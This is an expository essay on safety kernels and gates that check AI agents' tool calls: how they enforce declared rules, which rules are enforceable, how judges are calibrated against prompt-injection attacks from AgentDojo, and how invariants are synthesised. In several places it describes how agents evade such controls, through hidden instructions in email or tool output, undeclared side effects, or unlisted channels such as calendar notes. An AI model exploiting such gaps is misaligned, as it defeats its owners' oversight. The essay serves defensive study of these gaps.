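# Why a safety kernel for AI agents enforces only the rules it is given, and how far those rules can be generated automatically

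## What a safety kernel does and what it must be given

A safety kernel is a small trusted program that stands between an AI agent and its tools. Every action the agent proposes must pass through the kernel, which blocks any that would break a declared rule. The design comes from computer security, where similar programs have guarded classified files since the 1970s. Researchers later tried it on a surgical device, a nuclear reactor and traffic lights. Interest has revived because language models now send email, spend money and change files with little supervision, and developers want limits that do not depend on the model obeying its prompt.

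A safety kernel can guarantee that the declared rules hold, but it cannot determine from its own inputs which rules ought to hold. Someone has to supply them, and the kernel does not block harm that no rule describes. Some researchers are trying to generate the rules automatically, using policy documents, records of past behaviour or language models. How far they can get depends on what a kernel needs before it can make its first decision, which is much more than a list of prohibitions.

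### Agents, states and rules

An agent is a language model or other AI system that acts by calling tools in a loop. A tool call is one proposed action with its arguments, such as transfer(recipient, amount). In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, points out that running the model changes nothing in the world by itself. A payment leaves the account only when the agent calls the payment tool. He therefore argues for putting the controls outside the agent. People want agents because they are flexible, and it is hard to restrict how a flexible system reasons without losing that flexibility. It is easier to restrict which tools it may call and with which arguments. These restrictions also hold when a hostile instruction hidden in an email has taken over the model's reasoning.

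For example, the owner of a small firm might give three rules to an assistant that handles the firm's email and payments. The assistant must not send personal data to anyone outside a list of approved recipients. It must not pay any one recipient more than $1,000 in a day. After the owner revokes its access, it must send no more messages or money.

The state is the record of facts that the kernel can read when it decides. For this assistant, the state might hold the total paid to each recipient today, the list of approved recipients and a flag for revoked access. A predicate is a test on a state or a tool call that returns true or false, for example "the total paid to this recipient today is at most 1,000". An invariant is a predicate that holds in every state the system reaches. Many invariants are trivial, such as "the number of emails sent is never negative". A requirement is an invariant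 that someone has decided ought to hold. It becomes a declared rule once a programmer has written it into the kernel. Kernel developers tend to call declared rules "invariants" too, which makes it easy to forget that someone decided they ought to hold.

A kernel can enforce some rules by reading only the call's arguments, such as Brooker's example of a policy that permits a refund when the amount is under 500. He also describes a stricter rule, under which a refund may not exceed the original price and each order gets only one refund. To enforce that rule, the kernel also needs state, because it has to look up the price paid and the refunds already made.

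### One decision, step by step

ClampAI, an open-source Python package from 2026, is small enough to follow in full. Its only named author is Ambar, at the National University of Singapore, and its guarantees are Ambar's own claims. Ambar compares the kernel to a strict bank teller. The agent submits a proposed action, its cost and the changes it will make to the state. The kernel checks these against the budget and the rules, then either allows the action or rejects it with a reason.

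The tool's developer writes an effect declaration, which describes what a call to the tool changes in the state. In ClampAI, each effect consists of a key, an operation and a value. The operation can be set, increment, decrement, multiply, append, remove or delete. Because the declaration is data, the kernel can apply an effect such as "increment this recipient's total by 200" to a copy of the state and inspect the result before any money moves.

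Suppose the assistant has already paid a supplier 900 today and now proposes transfer(supplier, 200). The developer has given the agent a budget of 50 units and set each call to use 2. This budget limits how much the agent may do and is separate from the money in the account. ClampAI's kernel handles the proposal in six steps.

1. It checks that the cost reaches a fixed minimum above zero. With a minimum of 0.01 and a budget of 50, no run can exceed 5,000 steps, so the loop must end.
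2. It checks that the remaining budget covers the 2 units.
3. It checks that the run has not reached its step limit.
4. It applies the declared effect to a copy of the state. The supplier's total on the copy goes from 900 to 1,100.
5. It tests every blocking rule on the copy. "At most 1,000" returns false for 1,100.
6. It rejects the call and reports which rule failed. The real total is still 900 and the budget is still 50. Had every test returned true, the kernel would have made the copy the new state and charged the 2 units.

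Let s be the current state, e the declared effect and P₁, …, Pₙ the declared rules. The kernel computes s′ = e(s), and for a call within budget it commits s′ only if P₁(s′) ∧ … ∧ Pₙ(s′) is true. A transfer of 100 would have brought the total to exactly 1,000 and been committed.

If the rules hold in the initial state, and the kernel commits only states that pass every test, then by induction the rules hold in every state the system reaches, regardless of the agent's motives or reasoning. The kernel thus turns a requirement that someone wants the system to meet into an invariant that it always meets.

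Ambar lists eight guarantees, labelling six as proven and two as conditional on stated assumptions. The others include that spending never exceeds the budget, that a rejected call leaves the state untouched and that the decision log reveals tampering. In Ambar's own tests, the package caught 35 of 39 attacks. The other four got past an earlier classification stage before the kernel had a slip to check. The published performance figures call for some caution because an average of 0.061 milliseconds per check works out at roughly 16,000 checks a second, but the same table gives about 45,600. The induction does not depend on any of these numbers, but it covers only the kernel's own record. A call with undeclared effects can change the world without changing that record.

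### What people supplied beforehand

Someone chose the figure of 1,000; none of the six steps produced it. Someone also chose a number of less obvious things. For the email-and-payments assistant's three rules, the owner and the developer must between them provide at least the following.

| Rule | State variables | Effect declarations | Predicate | Thresholds and lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap | Total paid to each recipient today | A transfer adds its amount to the recipient's total | The total is at most the cap | The cap of 1,000; the hour at which a day begins |
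| Personal data | Text and recipient of the outgoing message | A send puts its text and recipient into the state | The recipient is on the list, or the text contains no personal data | The approved recipients; a definition of personal data |
| Revoked access | The revocation flag; the count of sends; the count at the moment of revocation | A send or transfer adds one to the count | If the flag is set, the count has not grown since | Who may set the flag |

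ClampAI includes 25 ready-made rule templates, which reduce the developer's typing more than the number of decisions the developer must make. The rate limit template needs the name of a counter and a maximum. The personal data template looks for social security numbers, card numbers, email addresses and phone numbers in the fields the developer names. It does not look for medical diagnoses or check whether the recipient is approved. Another template roughly fits the third rule, but it blocks every action once a flag is set, so the assistant could no longer even look up a calendar entry. Only one of the 25, a ban on deleting email, needs no arguments. The developer also decides whether each rule blocks a call or only logs a warning.

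What a rule restricts can depend on the effect declaration, as one of Ambar's examples shows. The rule no_large_transfers requires the state variable transferred_usd to be at most 1,000, and Ambar describes it as a ban on single transfers above 1,000 dollars. That description is correct if the effect declaration sets the variable to the amount of each new transfer. If the declaration instead adds each transfer to the variable, the same predicate caps the running total, and the second of two 600-dollar transfers fails. The kernel enforces either version equally reliably because it evaluates the predicate, not the description.

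The state supplied to the kernel can also be wrong without any visible failure. In the introductory example for the package, Ambar protects an email tool with the personal-data template and points the template at a field named "output". The function that supplies the state sets this field to an empty string on every call, and nothing in the example copies the message body into it. As written, the rule tests an empty string and passes, whatever the email contains. A developer who copied the example would have no protection for personal data, even though the rule was declared and the kernel was working.

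### Enforcing and declaring in Agentic Redux

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents a more formal system with the same division of labour. The system, Agentic Redux, is a multi-agent architecture that grew out of healthcare billing software. In the paper's opening example, two agents share a budget of 100,000 dollars. One may spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. The budget covers either purchase alone but not both, and each agent can read only its own slice of the state. Neither agent can spend directly. Both send proposals to a "meta-agent", which despite its name is a plain checklist of rules with access to the whole state. It commits a proposal only if every rule would still hold afterwards, and it logs each decision, including the rule that a rejected proposal would have broken.

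Sterling's first theorem is that if the initial state satisfies the declared invariants, every reachable state does too, for any client program and any sequence of responses from models and tools. Informally, the proof is the induction given above for ClampAI, since only the meta-agent can change the global state and it commits only states that satisfy the invariants. Sterling works this out in the typed lambda calculus, a formal model of programming languages, so that the guarantee covers agents that hallucinate, follow injected instructions or were built to do harm.

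Sterling states that the architecture enforces the invariants declared by the ontology, which is a structured description of a field of work, including its entities, processes and policies. A human expert writes the ontology, and a language model then turns each policy and each precondition of a process into an invariant. To check the result, Sterling suggests that a person trace a typical case from start to finish and look for any forbidden step that no invariant blocks.

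The billing domain shows some of what the expert has to know. Arizona's AHCCCS health programme covers three definitive drug tests in 90 days for a patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days, but only one every 7 days for a patient in the first 30 days of abstinence. Sterling describes a patient in the long-abstinent group whose definitive test on 23 March is negative. On 26 March a cheaper preliminary test detects opioids, and his provider orders a second definitive test the same day. The preliminary result moves him into the stricter group, so the programme will not pay for the second test. A billing agent using the previous day's record would treat that test as covered, but a meta-agent with the current record can refuse it. Every number in that decision comes from Arizona's regulations. In Sterling's other domain, the disclosure of security flaws, one invariant allows at most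 N reports to the same software maintainer within a set period, and whoever runs the system has to choose both N and the period.

Sterling also notes that the theorem does not cover badly specified invariants. If an invariant does not match the real policy, the system will still enforce it and misbehave in practice. A human supervisor is allowed to commit a change that violates an invariant, which gives some protection against a rule that is too strict. This does little about a missing rule, since the supervisor may never learn that there was anything to review.

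### From reference monitors to safety kernels

Both systems descend from the reference monitor, an idea from the Anderson panel's 1972 report on computer security for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a single mechanism through which every access to data must pass. The panel said it had to be correct, impossible to bypass, able to protect itself against tampering, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A security kernel is the stripped-down part of an operating system that implements such a monitor.

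These demands still separate stronger designs from weaker ones. Brooker's version uses ordinary network controls to prevent bypassing, so the environment that runs the agent can send packets only to the gateway, where the rules apply. ClampAI usually runs as a library inside the agent's Python process, and Ambar concedes that it does not withstand deliberate manipulation of Python's memory, although a developer can also run it as a separate server. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of shared process one of its main criticisms of existing tools for governing agents. It proposes an operating-system layer outside the agent that blocks every call unless a rule permits it.

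The panel's monitor enforced a policy it was given. For military secrets, that policy already existed in the classification scheme, which determined who could read which document and could be expressed in a short piece of mathematics. Operating systems for wider use had no single scheme to build in, so their designers separated enforcement from policy. Minear (1995), in *Providing Policy Control Over Object Operations in a Mach Based System*, argued for a strong separation between the mechanisms that enforce a policy and the software that makes policy decisions. Spencer, Smalley and colleagues (1998), in *The Flask Security Architecture*, wanted an operating system to supply mechanisms that could support a wide variety of policies.

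Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a kernel could guarantee properties other than security. He concluded that a kernel can rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. But safety has no counterpart to security's classification scheme. What counts as dangerous differs from one machine to the next, so engineers have to work it out for each one.

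Knight and Wika, in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* (1994), give a sense of how much work that is. They identified 42 safety policies for an experimental device that steers a small magnet through a patient's brain. One requires the current in the coils to drop to zero if the magnet moves faster than 2.0 millimetres a second, and another requires the total X-ray dose in an operation to stay below 100 millirem. They identified 43 policies for a research reactor at the University of Virginia and expected more as the analysis went on. The policies came from hazard analysis, in which engineers list possible accidents and trace each back to the failures that might cause it. Knight and Wika found that both sets fitted the same twelve categories and differed mostly in detail, so they hoped for one reusable kernel that would take the details as parameters.

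That hope was reasonable, and it concerned the mechanism. *On the enforcement of software safety policies* (Wika and Knight, 1995) then examined what a kernel needs in order to enforce policies dependably. Wika's dissertation from the same year, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, showed that a program can generate the kernel's source code from a policy specification, but only once that specification exists. The limit of 2.0 millimetres a second still had to come from people who understood the device and what it could do to a brain.

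In *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, Ammann (1994) built a small kernel based on Rushby's model and set two conditions for it. The kernel must control the variables in each safety predicate, and no sequence of operations, inside or outside the kernel, may make the predicate false. Ammann took the predicates from a published standard for traffic lights. For example, when two directions conflict, at least one must have a red light at all times in normal operation.

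The standard leaves a traffic engineer to set the length of the yellow light and the red pause after it for each direction. If the engineer chooses 4 seconds and 2 seconds, conflicting traffic must wait 6 seconds for its green. Traffic lights already have a separate hardware monitor, but it applies a general minimum of 2.6 seconds to every junction, so it would accept a 5-second wait at this one. Ammann's kernel rejects the 5-second wait because it holds the engineer's figures. For this fault, the extra protection comes from two numbers that a person chose for a particular junction. Ammann calls deriving and documenting the right predicates crucial, but leaves it outside the scope of the paper.

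## Which rules a kernel can enforce once they are declared

ClampAI, Agentic Redux and Ammann's traffic-light kernel all enforce rules that forbid some kind of state. An owner may also want something to happen, for example that every payment eventually receives a confirmation. A kernel that can only allow or block tool calls cannot guarantee this, however precisely a developer writes the rule. The personal-data rule has the right form, but the kernel has no reliable test for whether a message contains personal data, so it can enforce the rule only with some errors.

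### Safety properties

A run is the sequence of actions that a system carries out, and it may go on forever. Let P be the set of runs that a rule permits. The computer scientists Alpern and Schneider worked out the standard definition in the 1980s. P is a safety property if every forbidden run x has a finite beginning x₁…xₙ that nothing afterwards can repair:

For every x ∉ P there is an n such that x₁…xₙy ∉ P for every continuation y.

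Such a beginning is called a bad prefix. If the email-and-payments assistant pays a supplier 900 and then 200 on the same day, the two payments are a bad prefix for the daily cap of 1,000. A refund an hour later doesn't undo the violation, because the cap applies to the total paid out. The term "safety property" covers more than the everyday word "safety" and includes, for example, a ban on sending email on Tuesdays.

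The rule that every payment eventually receives a confirmation has no bad prefixes. If the assistant pays on Monday and no confirmation has arrived by Friday, one may still arrive on Saturday. Only an endless run in which the confirmation never arrives breaks the rule. The rule is therefore a liveness property, which roughly means that something good eventually happens. Formally, a liveness property is one that every finite run can be extended to satisfy. Alpern and Schneider also showed that any rule that each run satisfies or breaks on its own combines a safety property with a liveness property.

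### Monitors that can only stop a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Security kernels, reference monitors and firewalls are all monitors of this kind.

The monitor observes only one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. It cannot observe later steps, and the program might end at any moment, so once a finite run breaks the rule, every continuation must count as breaking it too. The monitor also has to reject a forbidden run after a finite number of steps. Together these conditions define a safety property. Rushby had reached the same conclusion about kernels in 1989, but Schneider notes that Rushby's argument was informal and tied to the particular operations kernels support.

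A monitor cannot enforce some rules because they compare runs with each other. Suppose the owner wants outgoing messages to reveal nothing about a medical file. A message reveals something if it would have read differently had the file been different, and the monitor has no access to that other run. Developers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor then needs only two states, one for before the first file read and one for after it. But the rule also blocks every harmless message the program tries to send after that read.

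A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a guarantee that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment and is final. The monitor cannot prevent the violation by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is instead a number of program steps, stopping the program does prevent the violation.

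For the same reason, a kernel cannot ensure that a payment is confirmed within an hour. It can enforce a rule that the confirmation must come within the next ten actions, by refusing the tenth action unless it is the confirmation. But the agent may stop acting before then, which leaves the payment unconfirmed without breaking the rule. Schneider describes a rule for online sellers with the same weakness. After taking a customer's money, the seller may do nothing except provide the service, but is free to stop altogether.

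### Monitors that hold actions back

In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. They called a monitor with both powers an edit automaton. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), they extended the analysis to runs that never end and proved that edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

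The extra power comes from holding actions back. When the program asks to make a payment, the monitor stores the request and reports that the payment went through. When the program issues the confirmation, the monitor releases both. If no confirmation comes, the monitor never releases the payment, so nobody outside sees an unconfirmed payment.

This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, which an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. On a compliant run, the monitor therefore keeps reaching points where it can release everything it holds. The payment rule is a renewal property if one confirmation covers all earlier payments, but not if each payment needs its own. In the run pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3 and so on, every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always awaiting confirmation.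 A monitor that has to preserve the order of the actions therefore never reaches a point where it can safely release them all. Ligatti and colleagues make this argument about resources that a program opens and closes.

Holding back an AI agent's actions often fails for a simpler reason, which is that the agent usually needs the result of an action before it can continue. Ligatti and colleagues concede that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the agent to receive the reply and then decide not to send it. In their 2003 report, they add that delaying an action often changes the behaviour of a program that needs its result. For example, a payment tool might return a transaction number that the agent must quote in the confirmation, and a monitor that is holding back the payment has no genuine number to give it.

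In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves that no gate in front of an irreversible payment can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it may stop an agent that would have followed the rule by confirming afterwards. If the gate allows the payment, the money is gone and the agent may never confirm. Replacing the payment with an equivalent one leaves the same problem, and replacing it with anything else changes a legitimate request.

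A developer can avoid the problem by declaring a different rule. "No payment leaves before a manager has approved it" is a safety property, and a kernel can enforce it. But this rule slows payments down, and it cannot replace the original if the confirmation is a receipt the supplier issues after the money arrives. Someone has to decide whether the enforceable rule is an acceptable substitute.

### Ray's theorem

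Ray's proof about payments is part of a more general theory of what a kernel can enforce on agents that call tools. The paper was under review when Ray released it, but its central theorem builds on established results and has a full proof.

In Ray's model, the safety kernel is called a gate. It reads the proposed action, the values of certain predicates and the history, which is the sequence of actions that have taken effect. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. A blocked action has no effect, so it does not enter the history. ClampAI's kernel instead reads a state that summarizes any past actions the rules depend on.

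A gate is sound if the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters an action in a run of proposals that complies with the policy. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and a gate that allows everything is transparent. Ray counts a policy as enforced only when the gate is both.

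Fix a list of predicates and take any policy that permits at least one run. Ray proves that a gate of a certain kind can enforce this policy if and only if two conditions hold:

- The policy is a safety property.
- An automaton of the same kind can recognise the policy's good prefixes, meaning the finite runs that do not contain a bad prefix.

The automaton has a finite set of control states, counters, and a limited number of registers for data such as names. It can keep a separate counter for each recipient and can use the predicates on the list. For the daily cap, it keeps one total per recipient per day. The rule on revoked access needs only a flag.

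Ray shows that these conditions are sufficient by having the gate run the automaton alongside the agent and block any action that would take the automaton into a bad state. The proof that the policy must be a safety property is by contradiction. Suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden run x has no bad prefix, so every finite beginning of x is also the beginning of a permitted run. If the agent proposes the actions of x one by one, the gate has the same information at each step as it would have had in a permitted run, so a transparent gate must allow each action. It therefore allows all of x, which the policy forbids. Ray shows that a gate that makes random choices cannot enforce such a policy either.

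The model assumes that blocking an action is always safe. This assumption suits email and payments better than physical machines. The magnet in the surgical device that Knight and Wika studied could keep moving while a kernel refused commands. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues warn that waiting until a run is about to break the rule may be too late for a learning agent. A common alternative is a shield, which identifies actions that could lead to a later violation and blocks or replaces them. To compute a shield in advance, engineers need both the rule and a model of how the environment behaves.

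### The predicates the theorem takes as given

Ray states the theorem "relative to" a fixed list of predicates supplied from outside. The theorem assumes that each predicate returns the right answer, and the gate has no other information about meaning. If the list includes "this message contains personal data" and the answer is always correct, the gate can enforce the personal-data rule perfectly. Without that predicate or an equivalent one, the gate may be unable to distinguish a message about a patient's diagnosis from one about lunch.

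The policy is also an input to the theorem. A gate can enforce a daily cap of 1,000 or 10,000 equally well. A developer can use the theorem to show that a proposed rule is enforceable, but not to choose between enforceable rules or to decide which predicates to put on the list.

Even a predicate that looks mechanical depends on someone's knowledge of the system. Schneider points out that his ban on sending after a file read works only if the predicate for sending covers every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. The assistant, for example, might be able to attach a note to a calendar invitation. If the developer's definition of sending leaves out invitations, the assistant can keep sending notes through them while the kernel enforces the revocation rule exactly as written.

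### Checking a policy before it runs

A developer would like to know in advance whether a policy can ever block anything. Ray calls a policy nontrivial if it has at least one bad prefix. A policy without one permits everything, usually because its developer made a mistake.

For some policy languages this question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every policy. Two counters are enough to make it undecidable if the policy can raise them, lower them and test them for zero. A machine with two such counters, called a Minsky machine, can imitate any computer program. Ray translates each machine into a policy that carries out one instruction whenever the agent performs an action called "tick". The machine's halt instruction is the policy's bad state, so the policy can block something only if the machine eventually halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general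 method can determine whether a program halts. Enforcing such a policy is still straightforward, because the gate only has to carry out one instruction per action.

Ray also identifies a more restricted language in which the question can be answered. Its counters can only go up. A rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter, and the counters for one recipient cannot affect those for another. The language can still express spending caps, quotas, bans on sending after revocation and requirements to log in before access. A daily cap is possible because the policy starts a new counter each day instead of resetting the old one, but it needs a trusted clock to supply the date.

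Two simplifications make the analysis possible. First, all totals over the cap can be treated as one value, because a total never decreases. With a cap of $1,000 and payments in whole dollars, the analysis therefore has to consider only 1,002 values for each total (0 to 1,000, plus "over the cap"). Second, recipients do not affect one another, so if the agent can exceed the cap for anyone, it can do so in a run with a single recipient. The problem is then in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, though the time required may still grow exponentially.

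The check would catch a rule that contradicts itself and so never applies. It would not catch a cap of 10,000 that should have been 1,000, because that policy still blocks something. Checking the rule alone would also miss the mistake in ClampAI's introductory example, where the code passes an empty string to a working rule.

### False blocks and missed violations

"Contains personal data" is a semantic predicate, a test about meaning that only a fallible judge can evaluate. The judge, usually a language model or another trained classifier, scores each proposed action, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but causes more false blocks, in which the gate refuses a legitimate call.

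Suppose that a judge scores 220 outgoing messages from 0 to 100, and that 20 of them break the personal-data rule. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Block at or above | Missed violations (of 20) | False blocks (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 (40%) | 4 (2%) |
| 50 | 3 (15%) | 30 (15%) |
| 20 | 1 (5%) | 100 (50%) |
| 0 | 0 | 200 (100%) |

An owner who wants to miss no more than 5% of violations must accept that the gate will block half of the legitimate messages, or find a better judge. Ray makes this tradeoff precise with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. For any fixed information and tolerated miss rate, there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. The best rule blocks the actions whose observed features are most typical of violations relative to legitimate actions. Extra information cannot make the best possible rule worse, although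 a particular judge may use it poorly.

Even if a judge rarely misses a violation, the chance that at least one gets through grows with the number of attempts. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each violation and an agent attempts 20, that probability is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Ray chooses a threshold by conformal calibration, which starts from actions already labelled as violations. With n such examples and a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score among them, where k is (n + 1)δ rounded down. If k is zero, the gate blocks everything. The method guarantees the target on average, provided that future violations resemble the labelled ones in a specific statistical sense. A target of 5% requires at least 19 labelled violations. Ray's step-by-step version limits the risk over a run of 20 actions to 5% by setting a target of 0.25% per action, which requires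 at least 399 labelled violations. A developer who calibrates a judge this way must therefore obtain the labels and choose the target.

### How 23 judges performed

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face hostile instructions hidden in their data. Ray classed the 97 ordinary user tasks as legitimate and the 35 attackers' goals as violations. The judges ranged from small open models to commercial ones such as Claude Opus 4.5.

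A standard measure of a judge is its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate item, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently do better. Ray compared the other judges with Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model with an AUC of 0.813, and found none that was reliably better. With only 132 items, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

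At a target miss rate of 5%, calibration made all 23 judges block everything. This reflects the shortage of labelled violations more than the quality of the judges. Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, and each half held only 17 or 18 violations, just below the 19 that this target requires. At a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the violations but blocked 78.0% of the legitimate instructions. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of the violations, but the uncertainty range reached 26.4%, so the data could not confirm that it met the target.

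These figures are a poor guide to how the same judges would perform on real tool calls. The judges saw only the instructions, without the preceding conversation or tool results, and some of the attackers' goals contained nothing to show where they came from. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.98. At a target of 10%, it missed 6.4% of violations and had a false-block rate of 3%. Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in that set but 54% of those from AgentDojo, with false-block rates of 9% and 10% respectively. A judge's performance on one kind of violation may therefore not predict its performance on another.

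Ray ran another experiment to isolate the effect of knowing who gave an instruction. Each of its 123 pairs contained the same tool call twice, once instructed by the user and once by untrusted tool output, so a judge that saw only the call would have had to guess. With the source included, the 7-billion-parameter judge ranked the unauthorised call as riskier 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The source helped smaller judges little or not at all. The 3-billion-parameter judge scored 56.1%, and the half-billion-parameter judge scored 50%, the same as guessing.

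Ray also used judges to gate a working agent's tool calls, and ran 949 AgentDojo episodes with each setup. Attackers succeeded in 45 episodes without a gate and in 4 with the 3-billion-parameter judge, but that gate blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. A more lenient gate using the 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12% of calls, but attackers still succeeded in 30 episodes, and the improvement over no gate was not statistically significant.

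Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. In a paired rerun of 389 episodes with the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. Ray proves that tests on fixed examples cannot reveal this effect in general. Two agents can have the same behavior and judge scores without a gate, but after a block, one might stop while the other proposes a new violation. To measure a threshold's benefits and harms, the developer has to run the agent with the gate in place.

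## Invariants that can be computed and requirements that must be chosen

Ray's theorem takes the policy as an input. Computer scientists have been writing programs that generate invariants since at least the 1970s. This seems to contradict the claim that a kernel cannot generate its own rules, but only because people use the word "invariant" for three different things.

People choose requirements, such as the daily cap of $1,000 per recipient. A supporting invariant is one that a person or program works out to prove that a given requirement holds. An observed regularity is a predicate that was true in all recorded runs, whether or not anyone wants it to be. For example, the email-and-payments assistant may never have paid anyone on a Sunday, but an urgent invoice could change that. Programs can extract regularities from logs. They can also compute supporting invariants and prove that these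 hold in every run, but people must first choose the requirement that the invariants support.

### A budget with pending payments

Suppose the owner gives the assistant $100 for the month. When the assistant requests a payment, the kernel either refuses it or adds the amount to a total called "pending". The bank settles pending payments later, and the kernel has no way to stop it. The owner's requirement is that the total spent never exceeds 100. Both totals start at zero, all amounts are in whole dollars, and three things can happen:

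| Step | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant requests a payment of a | spent + pending + a ≤ 100 | pending grows by a |
| The bank settles | None | spent grows by the pending total, and pending returns to 0 |
| The owner cancels | None | pending returns to 0 |

The requirement holds in this system, but the simple induction that worked for ClampAI cannot prove it. ClampAI's kernel tests every rule before each change to the state, whereas here the bank changes the total spent without any test. For example, a state with 90 spent and 30 pending satisfies "spent is at most 100", but one settlement raises the total spent to 120. This state never arises, because the kernel would have refused the request that led to it, but a proof that assumes only the requirement cannot rule it out.

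The proof needs an inductive invariant. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a predicate must meet three conditions:

1. It is true in every initial state.
2. If it is true in a state, it is still true after any step the system can take.
3. Every state in which it is true satisfies the requirement.

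"Spent is at most 100" fails condition 2, but the predicate "spent is at most 100, and spent plus pending is at most 100" meets all three conditions. It is true at the start, when both totals are zero. A request preserves it because the kernel checks the sum of spent and pending. A settlement moves money from pending to spent, so the sum stays the same, and the new total spent cannot exceed that sum, which was already at most 100. A cancellation can only reduce the sum. The predicate also meets condition 3 because it contains the requirement.

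The added clause is a supporting invariant. The owner never asked for it and may not care about pending payments, but it helps the developer by identifying what the kernel has to check. A kernel that compared only spent + a with 100 would approve two $60 requests before the bank had settled either, and the total spent would reach $120.

### Finding the missing clause mechanically

A program can find this clause by working backwards from the forbidden states, those with more than 100 spent. It first looks for steps that lead from a permitted state to a forbidden one. Only a settlement increases the total spent, and the new total is spent plus pending. A settlement therefore leads to a forbidden state when spent plus pending exceeds 100, so the program excludes such states by adding the clause "spent plus pending is at most 100". It then finds that no step can break the new clause and that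 the initial state satisfies both clauses, so it stops.

This procedure requires no judgment, but it cannot start without the figure of 100. If the owner had wanted a cap of 80, the program would have added "spent plus pending is at most 80" and found that the kernel permits a request that breaks this clause. It would have reported a real violation, in which the assistant requests $81 and the bank settles. The system is the same in both cases, but changing the requirement changes both the candidate clause and the verdict.

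Practical tools do the same thing on systems too large to work through by hand. One well-known method, IC3, finds a state that leads to a violation, such as 90 spent and 30 pending, and then looks for a general clause that excludes this state and many similar ones. IC3 is also called property-directed reachability, where the property is the requirement the user supplies.

The theory of these tools also takes the requirement as given. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) proves that a suitable inductive invariant exists within a chosen family of predicates exactly when a certain approximation of the reachable states lies entirely inside P, the set of states the requirement allows. P is given as part of the problem. In *Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants*, Feldman, Sagiv and colleagues (2020) showed that a program can find some kinds of invariant efficiently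 if every state outside the invariant that is one bit away from a state inside it can reach a bad state within a few steps. The difficulty of the search can therefore also depend on which states someone has labelled bad.

### The set of all reachable states

Some methods compute invariants without starting from a requirement. The most informative result they could produce is the set of all states the system can reach. *A minimalistic look at widening operators* (2009) describes this set as the strongest invariant, and it is the intersection of all predicates that meet conditions 1 and 2. The weakest invariant, the set of all possible states, also meets both conditions but is useless for proving anything interesting.

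A program can compute the reachable set of a small finite system by starting from the initial state and repeatedly adding every state one step away. In the budget example, the first round adds the states in which the assistant has requested between 1 and 100 dollars, for a total of 101 including the initial state. The second round adds the states that follow a settlement, bringing the total to 201. The third adds the states that follow a new request after a settlement, bringing it to 5,151. A fourth round adds nothing, so the list is complete.

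The list contains every total the system can produce, but it doesn't show which of the 5,151 states are bad. None are if the owner wants a cap of 100, but 1,275 are if the owner wants a cap of 50. The list is the same in both cases because it was computed without using the owner's choice of cap. A list for the faulty kernel that ignores pending payments would include a state with 120 spent, without distinguishing it from the other reachable states.

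For systems with too many states to list, a program can sometimes compute the strongest invariant of a particular form. Suppose the budget system also records how much money remains. A method that Karr published in 1976 can find linear equations such as spent + pending + remaining = 100 without being given them. It finds all such equations that hold for programs that update their variables by linear formulas and have no conditions on their steps. *Strong Invariants Are Hard* (2023) reviews the result that once programs can test conditions, as the kernel does with each request, no algorithm can compute the strongest invariant of this form for all of them.

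An equation found this way describes the program as written. It is useful, and a developer might well want to keep it true. But if a mistake made the program lose a dollar at each settlement, the method would look for equations that the faulty program satisfied.

### What the undecidability results rule out

Several well-known theorems limit what programs can determine about other programs, but they do not show that a kernel cannot generate its own requirements.

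Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The answer is still easy to find for many individual programs, as it was for the budget.

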